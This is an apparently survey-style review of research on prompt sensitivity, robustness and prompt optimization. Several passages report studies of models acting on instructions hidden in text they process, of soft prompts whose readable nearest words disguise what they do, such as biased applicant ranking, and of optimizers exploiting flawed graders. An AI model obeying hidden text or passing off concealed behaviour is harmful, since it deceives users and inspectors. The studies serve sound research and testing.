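A model that followed the instruction would do no better with the paraphrase question. One author checked 30 training pairs and found that the premise implies the hypothesis in 17 of them, but only one pair is a paraphrase. Such a model would answer "yes" once and "no" 29 times. It would be right on 14 of the 30 pairs, namely the paraphrase and the 13 in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis.

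A high score with a misleading template means the model did not follow the template's instruction. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have followed the instruction or may have failed at both the instructed task and the original one.

Webson and Pavlick reject the idea that the high scores come from models ignoring the template altogether, since such models would do equally well with all five kinds. Another explanation is that the model infers the task from the examples. Their labels answer the inference question, so they contradict a misleading instruction, and training on them rewards the model for disregarding it. This fits most of the results with examples, but it can't explain how T0++ scored 78% without any. In that case, the form of the input and what the model had learned in T0's earlier training must have been enough.

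If the instruction matters little because the model is trained on examples, wording should matter more when the weights are frozen. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested frozen LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions, called Alpaca, on a difficult inference dataset. They tried 1,536 combinations of model, examples and wording. The instruction attached to the final question affected accuracy more than any other factor, and its effect also varied the most across set-ups. But the researchers had grouped some of the instructions by performance, which partly guarantees a large effect. All the instructions also described the real task, so the result shows that frozen models are sensitive to phrasing but doesn't show that they understand it.

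### Label words mattered more

Webson and Pavlick also tried 13 sets of label words. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points, far more than changing the kind of template did. Even with sensible pairs such as "agree" and "disagree", the model learned more slowly than with "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples.

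A good instruction helped little when the label words were arbitrary, as Le Scao and Rush also found on this dataset. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and used "yes" and "no" as labels than from one that asked the right question but used "cat" and "dog". A person given the right question would only have to learn which animal means "yes".

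### How people respond to the same instructions

The original argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, 2023) tested this on the 504 crowdworkers who remained after they excluded those who answered too quickly. Each worker first answered a single test question, without feedback. For the misleading instructions, the researchers picked sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task have opposite answers, so each response showed which task the worker had done.

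People largely ignored the irrelevant remarks and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With the remark about Middle English, they scored 79% on inference, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with that template. The new test used easier sentence pairs, but the result still removes much of the reason to treat success with irrelevant text as a sign of poor understanding.

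When the instructions were misleading, people usually did the task as instructed, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to do inference anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on inference, while GPT-4 and T0++ scored 100%. These percentages are rough, because the models were tested on only five sentence pairs for each misleading instruction.

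A small pilot with students suggests that people, like language models, can infer a task from labeled examples despite misleading instructions. One student was told to identify paraphrases but got feedback based on the inference answers, and soon worked out which answers counted as correct. Of the students told to judge grammar, one worked out the real task and another never did. A human parallel is harder to find for T0++, which disregarded misleading instructions without seeing any labels.

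### Soft prompts that resemble any chosen text

People can read a text prompt directly, but for a soft prompt they can only list the nearest real words, as Lester and colleagues did. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested in *Prompt Waywardness* whether these words reveal what the prompt does. They hypothesized that, for any task and any text of a given length, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest words and does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of that length.

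To find such prompts, they kept GPT-2 frozen and added a distance term to the usual loss:

loss′(p) = loss(p) + γ × (1/L) × Σ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²

Here p₁ to p_L are the tuned vectors, and e₁ to e_L are the model's vectors for the tokens of the chosen text. The added term is the average squared distance between them. A higher γ keeps the prompt closer to the text but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Most experiments used γ = 0.01, and tuning started from the vectors of the chosen text.

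The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 sentences from a large collection of ordinary text and code. These are the averages for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with the accuracy of prompts tuned without the distance term for comparison:

| Task | Accuracy without the term | Accuracy with the term | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
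| SST-5 (five levels of sentiment) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (question types) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The words nearest to one prompt for sentiment classification were a line of programming code. Prompts pulled toward a correct description of the task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for those pulled toward unrelated text.

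This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. Suppose "flip" is the vector (1, 0), "great" is (0, 1), and the nearest word is the one with the highest dot product. Then (1.2, 0.5) and (0.9, −0.8) both have "flip" as their nearest word, but they are quite different inputs, and a deep network can produce very different outputs from them. On SST-2, the loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Very short prompts have fewer numbers to adjust, and with four vectors the overlap with the chosen text was below 60%.

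Khashabi and colleagues warn that a vendor could supply a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and disadvantages a minority group, even though its nearest words describe a fair procedure. A customer who tested it on a few applications might not notice the harm. In the experiment, the added term deliberately pulled the prompts toward unrelated text, so the result does not show that ordinary tuning produces deceptive words. Still, an inspector cannot establish from the nearest words that a prompt is safe, and has to test its behaviour, including on the groups it might harm.

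Reading a text prompt avoids this problem because its words are the model's actual input. A reader still can't tell from those words what the model will do, as T0++'s 78% on the grammar question shows.

### Prefixes with wrong answers

Wrong examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a list of questions with absurd answers before the real question. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They expected models to imitate the errors.

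Only one of the six models, the question-answering model UnifiedQA, did much worse. Its accuracy over ten datasets fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the other five models changed by between −2.8 and +3.2 points. A prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the wrong answers may not have caused the drop. In one sentiment task, the prefix made UnifiedQA favour numbers, which were common in the prefix's answers, over "positive" and "negative". The model may have been imitating the form of the answers more than their inaccuracy.

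Burns and colleagues used the prefix to test a way of reading answers from a model's internal vectors. Their method completes each question with both "yes" and "no", and learns to turn the resulting vectors into probabilities p₊ and p₋ that each version is true. It uses no correct answers and minimizes

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. On UnifiedQA, this method's accuracy rose slightly with the prefix, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model still contained the information needed for the right answers.

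Such methods still depend on the prompt, however. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports that they did poorly on questions about common misconceptions when used with a default prompt on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to take questions literally.

### The cost on more obedient models

None of the recent studies below reruns the five kinds of template, but Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, come close. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models either a normal instruction or one that conflicts with the usual task, such as choosing a wrong option or reporting the opposite sentiment. They scored both against the original correct answer, as Webson and Pavlick had done. The figures are averages over three wordings, for reading-comprehension questions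 (RACE-M) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes):

| Parameters | RACE-M, normal | RACE-M, told to answer wrongly | Reviews, normal | Reviews, told to give the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 69.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 37.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 24.6 | 90.4 | 48.7 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 | 14.0 |

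On RACE-M, the conflicting instruction lowered the smallest model's score by about 1 point and the largest model's by 91. Misleading prompts therefore do more harm to models that follow instructions more closely, at least when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. The same presumably applies to a mistaken rule in a long optimized prompt, though this study did not test one.

Some of the remaining "correct" answers come from models that followed the instruction to give the opposite label but misclassified the example. If a model mistakes a positive comment for a negative one and then reverses its answer, it ends up with the right label. On a set of social media comments, the largest model scored 90.2% with the normal instruction and 10.0% when told to give the opposite. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore also report results for only the examples that a model gets right under the normal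 instruction. On these, the largest model failed to follow the conflicting instruction only 2.7% of the time.

Larger models did not always follow instructions more often. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the original answer instead of double that answer 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion one. Results for the middle sizes also depended heavily on the wording. On financial news, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have mostly followed some and mostly ignored others. All the models come from one family and answered without a reasoning stage.

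Models that readily follow instructions may also act on text that the user did not mean as an instruction. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid three harmless notes, such as a request to revise a paragraph, in texts that models had to translate, edit or otherwise process. A model passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and followed none of the notes. Without a reasoning stage, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion).

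Because the scoring is strict, these pass rates are lower than the rates at which models resist a single note. If the notes were the only cause of failure and acted independently, a pass rate of 37.6% would mean resisting each note about 72% of the time, and 66.0% would mean about 87%. Reasoning before answering improved the results of the large Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token, but worsened those of smaller conventional ones. The leading commercial models generally did better than the Qwen3 family, though none was fully reliable.

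Irrelevant instructions can also lower accuracy. *KCIF* (2024) paired questions with rules that did not apply to them, such as adding one to any numeric answer when the answer was a word. These rules should have had no effect, but accuracy fell by 5 to 20%, even in the leading models of the time. An inapplicable rule seems to be harder to disregard than an irrelevant remark about zoning, perhaps because the model has to work out whether the rule applies.

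Instruction tuning can make a model more resistant to false claims in a prompt, but this resistance largely disappears when a passage supports the claim. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, put false claims into prompts for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. When the claim was a single sentence, the instruction-tuned versions accepted it in 22 to 37% of cases, compared with 65 to 87% for the versions without this tuning. When a short, coherent passage supported the claim, the tuned versions accepted it in 88 to 99% of cases, almost as often as the untuned ones.

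Adding a warning to the prompt only partly solves the problem. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models often did not mention conflicts in their instructions. When prompted to check for conflicts and ask about them, the models did ask, but they also asked for clarification when there was no conflict.

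## Tests of robustness: altered prompts, new data and other models

A prompt that works well may stop working when someone edits it, when the inputs change or when a new model replaces the old one. A high score on test examples from the same source as the tuning examples is weak evidence of how the prompt will perform after any of these changes. Researchers have mostly studied the changes separately, and few studies compare manual and optimized prompts on equal terms.

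### Shuffling and deleting tokens

*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compared AutoPrompt with a manual prompt on two inference datasets, CB and MNLI. Both methods used RoBERTa-large and 200 labelled examples, and the results are averages over four random samples. AutoPrompt put ten searched tokens between the blank ([MASK]) and the hypothesis. The manual template was "[hypothesis]? | [MASK], [premise]", so its only fixed text was punctuation.

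To compare methods that start from different accuracies, they used the rate of degradation, which is the share of accuracy lost:

rate of degradation = 1 − (average accuracy after the change / average accuracy before it)

In the first test, they put each prompt's tokens in a random order, ten times per prompt:

| Method | CB, original | CB, shuffled | MNLI, original | MNLI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
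| AutoPrompt | 68.3 | 54.2 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| Manual | 95.1 | 92.7 | 65.5 | 59.3 |

On CB, the rate of degradation is 1 − 54.2/68.3 = 0.21 for AutoPrompt and 0.03 for the manual prompt. (One sentence in the paper mislabels the shuffled CB scores as the original ones.) AutoPrompt chose each token to work with the others already in place, so their order plausibly matters.

The almost equal rates on MNLI, 0.10 and 0.09, are misleading because AutoPrompt had little accuracy above chance to lose. Guessing scores about 33% there. AutoPrompt scored only 4.4 points above that, and shuffling removed 3.4 of those points. The manual prompt lost 6.2 of its 32 points above chance.

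A more serious flaw in the comparison is that Ishibashi and colleagues trained all of RoBERTa's weights in the manual condition but left them frozen for AutoPrompt. Logan and colleagues had found that the text around the input matters less when the weights are trained, so the manual prompt's stability may have little to do with being written by hand.

The deletion tests support this explanation. After the researchers removed all three punctuation marks from the manual template, accuracy on CB was still 94.6%, so the trained model evidently didn't depend on them. On MNLI, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6%, and removing only the comma lowered it to 55.4%.

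AutoPrompt's accuracy on CB fell to between 59.4% and 65.6% when one token was missing, depending on which one, and to 51.3% without the last seven. The most common label covers about half of CB, so little was left of what the search had found. (A separate test that removed one token at random reports 56.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 62.9% over the ten positions.)

### Another dataset for the same task

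Ishibashi and colleagues also used each dataset to test what the methods had learned on the other. It is easiest to see the effect by comparing scores on the same test set:

| Method | CB, trained on CB | CB, trained on MNLI | MNLI, trained on MNLI | MNLI, trained on CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 68.3 | 42.9 | 37.7 | 36.1 |
| Manual | 95.1 | 43.8 | 65.5 | 43.4 |

The manual prompt's lead on CB shrinks from 27 points to 1. Its three punctuation marks were the same for both datasets, so the failure must come from the trained weights. CB and MNLI differ in their sources and annotation guidelines, and training on 200 examples of one apparently did not prepare the model well for the other.

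The published rates of degradation are harder to interpret because they compare scores on two different test sets. For AutoPrompt's transfer from MNLI to CB, the paper reports a loss of 0.12, but accuracy rises from 37.7% to 42.9%, so the formula gives −0.14.

In another test, two annotators edited the hypotheses of 100 sentence pairs. One premise mentions a family's eldest boy, and the original hypothesis, "The Wither's only had daughters", contradicts it. The annotators wrote one version that keeps the correct answer ("did not have sons") and one that reverses it ("had a boy").

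| Method | CB, original | CB, same answer | CB, reversed | MNLI, original | MNLI, same answer | MNLI, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 54.5 | 55.5 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Manual | 95.5 | 93.0 | 41.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 61.2 |

When edits reversed the correct answer, the manual prompt lost more accuracy on both datasets. On CB its rate of degradation was 0.56, compared with 0.22 for AutoPrompt. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt is more robust to such edits. But the manual prompt was 22 points more accurate on the edited MNLI pairs and about equally accurate on the edited CB pairs. A useless classifier that ignored the hypothesis could have a rate of degradation near zero.

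The drop from 95.5% to 41.8% is still a reason for caution about the manual condition. The model had apparently learned cues that predict CB's labels without learning to judge reliably whether one sentence follows from another, and Ishibashi and colleagues suspect that it overfitted during fine-tuning.

### Soft prompts on new subjects

If trained weights pick up a dataset's habits, freezing them might help. Lester and colleagues tested this with soft prompts. They tuned a prompt on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and applied it to six other question-answering datasets without further tuning. For comparison, they trained all the weights of the same model on SQuAD. The scores are F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

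| Test set | Material | All weights trained | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

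Lester and colleagues propose that a soft prompt has less opportunity to memorize a dataset's particular words and misleading cues. They also see larger gains on new datasets that differ more from Wikipedia. The results fit this only loosely. The soft prompt's average lead across the six new datasets is 2.0 points, but it disappears (−0.1) without TextbookQA, and the soft prompt did worse on questions about films. The TextbookQA gap is much larger than the variation between training runs.

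A second experiment used two datasets for recognizing paraphrases. After tuning on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the soft prompt scored 76.3% on sentences from news articles, compared with 73.1% for the fully trained model. When the news sentences were used for tuning and the Quora questions for testing, the soft prompt's accuracy was 0.5 points higher than the fully trained model's, and its F1 was 1.2 points lower.

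The experiments didn't include a manual prompt, so they can't show whether a hand-written one would have worked better on new subjects. Soft prompts can still overfit when the model's weights are frozen, since soft prompts for frozen models learned LAMA's most common answers.

### How fine-tuning can undo a robust prompt

A manual template can also be tested before and after finetuning. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, using RoBERTa-large and the template "[premise]? [MASK], [hypothesis]". They studied the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words. This works well on ordinary inference data but fails on pairs like "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned".

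HANS is a test set for this shortcut, in which half of the pairs support it and half are counter-examples. Utama and colleagues trained a model on up to 512 MNLI examples per class and measured its accuracy on both halves. On the pairs that test simple word overlap, accuracy fell below 10% on the counter-examples and reached 100% on the other half. The model had come to rely almost completely on the shortcut, even though its ordinary MNLI score kept improving.

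They found the same pattern with two other datasets, each paired with its own set of counter-examples. SNLI's is the Scramble Test, and PAWS does the same job for QQP, the Quora question pairs. The table gives medians after training on 512 examples per class, as accuracy except for QQP and PAWS, which use F1:

| Set-up | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
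| Manual template, frozen | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Manual template, weights trained | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Manual template, trained with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| No template, weights trained | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

The frozen model was much worse at the ordinary tasks but better on every challenge set. The template was the same in both cases, so its wording can't explain the difference.

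The penalty in the third row discourages the weights from moving far from their original values θ*:

L = α × L_task + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_task is the usual loss on the labelled examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α balances the two terms. On HANS, this method recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points that ordinary training had lost, but it lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. On the other two challenge sets, it recovered only about a third of the lost points. Freezing some of the model's layers gave mixed results.

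Utama and colleagues did not test searched or soft prompts, but their results are relevant to the early accuracy trials that updated the model's weights, including those of Zhou and colleagues. A manual prompt's high score in such a trial may partly reflect shortcuts that the model learned from the training data.

### Optimized prompts on harder problems

Current optimizers leave the weights frozen, so they can't damage the model in this way. They can still fill a prompt with rules that suit only the examples they saw. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this prompt distributional overfitting. They define it by comparing the loss on the training data with the loss on a different kind of data, D′:

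Δ = loss on D′ − loss on the training data

By one definition, a prompt overfits if optimization lowers the training loss and raises Δ, the gap between the error on new data and the training error. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes prompts that improve on new data. If optimization lowers the training error by 10 points and the error on new data by 5, Δ grows by 5 points. Accuracy on the new data is therefore easier to interpret than Δ.

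Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to prompts that are both long and narrow. They express this as

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope is the degree to which it is relevant to the inputs, from 0 to 1. For counting objects, "list each item before counting" has a broad scope, and a rule about whether tomatoes are vegetables has a narrow one. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 40, while a 300-token prompt with a scope of 0.5 has one of 150. The formula only describes the aim, because nobody can directly measure the scope of a rule written in English.

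Their method, also called TextReg, uses a language model's judgment instead. It modifies TextGrad's loop of criticism and rewriting in three ways:

1. Before each rewrite, a language model sorts the suggested corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style. It keeps only the general rules, and gives more weight to those that have come up before.
2. After the rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If either has happened, it writes a request to shorten or generalize the text.
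3. The next rewrite follows this request as far as it can without dropping a correction that the task needs.

The main test used logic puzzles about the order of objects and puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on versions with three objects, using 36 training examples, and tested them on versions with five and seven. They ran the training examples on Qwen2.5-7B and tested the prompts on four other small models. The results therefore combine robustness to new data with robustness to new models. These are the average accuracies over the four models, each based on four optimization runs except for the fixed prompt:

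| Prompt | Ordering, 5 objects | Ordering, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step-by-step prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextGrad with more model calls | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt on ordering and better on tracking, and each method averaged 53.2%. The study also optimized prompts on the word problems of GSM8K and tested them on two other arithmetic sets. Across all 24 combinations of model and test set, the fixed prompt beat TextGrad in 14, lost in 7 and tied in 3. On the new problems, simply asking for step-by-step reasoning would have worked about as well as running the optimizer.

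On new tracking problems with three objects, TextGrad raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.8%, while TextReg raised it to 86.0%. TextGrad would therefore have looked better on a test from the same source, although it did worse than TextReg on the harder puzzles.

TextReg beat the fixed prompt in 21 of the 24 combinations and lost in two. It is less clear that TextReg beat TextGrad because it avoids long, narrow prompts, since it also makes 174 calls to the stronger model that writes the prompts, while TextGrad makes 84. TextReg's lead on the four puzzle tests shrank by two thirds when Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad 180 calls by letting it choose among eight rewrites at each step. On tracking seven objects, the remaining difference was half a point.

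The growth of the prompts does fit their account. In a test of two of the models on the seven-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens over 12 steps, and accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's grew to 160 tokens, and accuracy rose to 47.0%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a third optimizer, REVOLVE, produced even shorter prompts and reached only 43.9%. Adding a length penalty to TextGrad also helped less than TextReg did.

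These experiments did not include GEPA, which writes longer prompts than any of the methods tested. In the deep-research study by Lumer and colleagues, GEPA's prompts contained lists of memorized answers but still improved results on new topics, so a long prompt with narrow content can work on new data.

### Edits that help one task and harm another

Even broad advice in a prompt can suit one task and hurt another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined the individual edits that optimizers make. Their main dataset has 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded the change in accuracy and classified the change in the text, using GPT-4o's ratings and searches for phrases such as "make sure to".

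A simple comparison of edits could be misleading, because optimizers don't choose edits at random. Suppose an optimizer adds a warning to 80% of weak prompts and 20% of strong ones. Weak prompts have more room to improve, which would make warnings look helpful. Gong and Wen therefore weighted each edit by the inverse of its estimated probability, given the state of the prompt before the edit. In this example, a warning added to a strong prompt would count four times as much as one added to a weak prompt.

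Only four associations remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons:

| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Added reminders, such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
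| Added requests for brevity or simplicity | Logical, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions | −8.3 points |

A plausible explanation for the last result is that asking a model to be brief suppresses the intermediate steps it needs. The arithmetic result is less reliable because most of it comes from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Average accuracy on these two datasets was already 97% before the edits, so an edit could lower the score far more than raise it.

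In one supporting check, Gong and Wen replace GPT-4o's rating of redundant information with word count. On sequential tasks, longer prompts went with larger gains, the opposite of the expected result. The two measures need not agree, since added words may be useful, but then word count can't confirm the rating.

The analysis is observational, as they emphasize. Optimizers often make several changes at once, and the weighting can't account for unrecorded causes. Researchers could test the resulting hypotheses directly by adding the same sentence to many prompts. If the associations hold up, filtering out narrow rules won't be enough to make a prompt transfer, because general instructions, such as a reminder to explain every step, can also hurt transfer.

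### Moving a prompt to another model

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimizers on the same task with eight models, including versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Every run started from a one-sentence prompt. The task was to solve puzzles from the chess website Lichess, 559 for optimization and 559 for testing. The model was given the position and the legal moves and had to find every move of the solution.

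The largest gain was on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which rose from 26.3% to 33.9% with an optimizer called SIMBA. Four of the eight models showed no significant gain from any optimizer. The researchers then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the others. (They left out the prompt from GPT-5.6 Luna because no optimizer had improved on the original.)

Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt for Flash Lite, which had the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the other seven models. The prompt for Jev 1.13 raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. Jev is among the weakest of the eight at these puzzles and, unlike the rest, chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text.

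The biggest improvement from Jev's prompt was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself averaged only 16.3%. A search can easily miss a good prompt that another search finds, so a prompt optimized on a model isn't necessarily the best one for it. Lesort and colleagues mention a similar result from the GEPA study, in which prompts from a small model beat optimizers that worked directly on a larger one.

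It is unclear what distinguishes the two prompts. Solved examples made up about 78% of the text in SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite, and such examples may suit some models better than others. Seven source prompts are too few to separate any effect of the examples from that of other differences.

The smallest of these changes mean little, since 0.18 points is a single puzzle. The significance tests account for variation between repeated runs on the same puzzles, but not for the choice of puzzles. Lesort and colleagues also chose each source prompt by its score on the test puzzles. This choice inflates the gain on the prompt's own model and makes the drop after transfer look larger than it is, but it can't easily explain why a prompt would make another model perform worse than the one-sentence original did.

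They also tested whether better puzzle-solving led to better play. Three models played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from each of ten starting positions, and Stockfish was also used to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. The optimized prompts did not significantly reduce the average gap, which for Flash Lite went from 0.56 to 0.53 pawns. Two of the models were checkmated less often, but with 30 games per prompt this is weak evidence. Advice that helps with puzzles may be of little use in games, because a puzzle always has a winning idea to find and most game positions do not.

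In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested prompts optimized for one model on other models, using ANLI, a set of inference questions written to be difficult for language models. They report limited success, with effects that varied in size and direction across pairs of models. On average, a model using another model's optimized prompt gave the same answer as it did with its own baseline prompt about 90% of the time.

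They also asked whether a borrowed prompt makes the recipient behave more like the model it came from. For each question, they took the log-odds of the answer, a measure of how strongly a model prefers one label to another. They then computed the correlation between two quantities:

donor's log-odds − recipient's log-odds, both with the baseline prompt

recipient's log-odds with the donor's prompt − recipient's log-odds with the baseline prompt

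A positive correlation means that the recipient moved toward the donor. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, but about zero for GPT-4o and slightly negative for Llama 3.1 8B. The high values may exaggerate the donor's influence because the recipient's baseline log-odds are subtracted in both quantities. Any prompt that made the recipient's answers less extreme would therefore tend to produce a positive correlation, whichever model the prompt came from. The differences between recipients are still a reason to test a borrowed prompt on each new model.

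### Why there is no single ranking

The studies change different things and compare different methods:

| Study | What changed | What it compared | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | Prompt tokens, dataset, inputs | Manual and searched prompts | Trained only with the manual prompt |
| Lester and colleagues | Subject of the questions | Soft prompts and full training | Frozen only with the soft prompt |
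| Utama and colleagues | Inputs that defeat a shortcut | One manual template | Frozen and trained |
| Fu and colleagues | Difficulty and model | A fixed prompt and several optimizers | Frozen |
| Lesort and colleagues | Model, and puzzles to play | A short seed and optimized prompts | Frozen |
| Chlenski and colleagues | Model | Baseline and optimized prompts | Frozen |

Only the first study compares manual and searched prompts under small edits, and its result is ambiguous because it treats the weights unequally. The study of harder puzzles is the fairest comparison on new data, but its fixed prompt is a generic request for step-by-step reasoning. Someone who had worked on the task might have written a better one.

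The ranking of the methods can also depend on the measure of robustness. When the correct answers were reversed, the manual prompt lost a larger share of its accuracy than AutoPrompt, but its remaining accuracy was much higher on MNLI and level with AutoPrompt's on CB. Remaining accuracy usually matters more when choosing a prompt to use, while the loss is more useful for finding out what a method has learned.

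None of these studies tests shuffled, shortened or reworded versions of the long instructions that GEPA writes. Small edits might have little effect, because these prompts often make the same point several times, or changing one rule might alter many answers. A direct test would apply the same edits to an optimized prompt and a carefully written manual one, then run both on the same frozen model.

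## Requirements the score leaves out and graders that can be gamed

An optimizer keeps the prompts that score best, so it can drop any requirement that the score leaves out. A prompt for a question-answering service might require a correct answer, a citation and a fixed format. If the score covers only the answer, a rewrite that produces more correct answers but loses the citations counts as an improvement. If the grader is flawed, the optimizer can also overfit to the metric by keeping prompts that score well because of those flaws.

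### A preregistered test of unscored requirements

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, looked for such losses in GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the candidate prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used them on HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD) and IFEval, a set of requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

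For the two question-answering tasks, the seed prompt asked the model to:

- reply with a single JSON object, a structured format that other software can read, and nothing else
- cite the paragraphs that support the answer (HotpotQA only)
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks the information
- keep the answer to 20 words

The optimizers received only one score, the share of answers that exactly matched the recorded ones. Code checked the other requirements afterwards.

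Han and Kim ran three optimizers on three tasks with three random seeds, then repeated all 27 runs with a safeguard, for 54 in total. Each run could call the task model at most 500 times and tried between one and ten prompts, far fewer than in the optimizers' original studies.

They measured the damage relative to the seed prompt, as the share of test questions with a new violation minus the share with a repaired one. Running the seed prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of questions, so larger changes are unlikely to be noise.

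On HotpotQA, exact matches rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%, while citation violations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. All three optimizers met the preregistered criterion for harm to unscored requirements. The other tasks showed little harm. On SQuAD 2.0, exact matches more than doubled and the model became slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. On IFEval, the seed prompt already scored 90.8%, and optimization hardly changed the score.

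### Answers cut off at 200 tokens

Violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim found that the optimized prompts often made the model reason in ordinary text before writing its JSON object. The study limited each response to 200 tokens, so many responses ended before the object appeared. Under the preregistered rules, a response without readable JSON counted as breaking every content requirement that applied to the question, so one missing answer could count as both a missing citation and an overlong answer.

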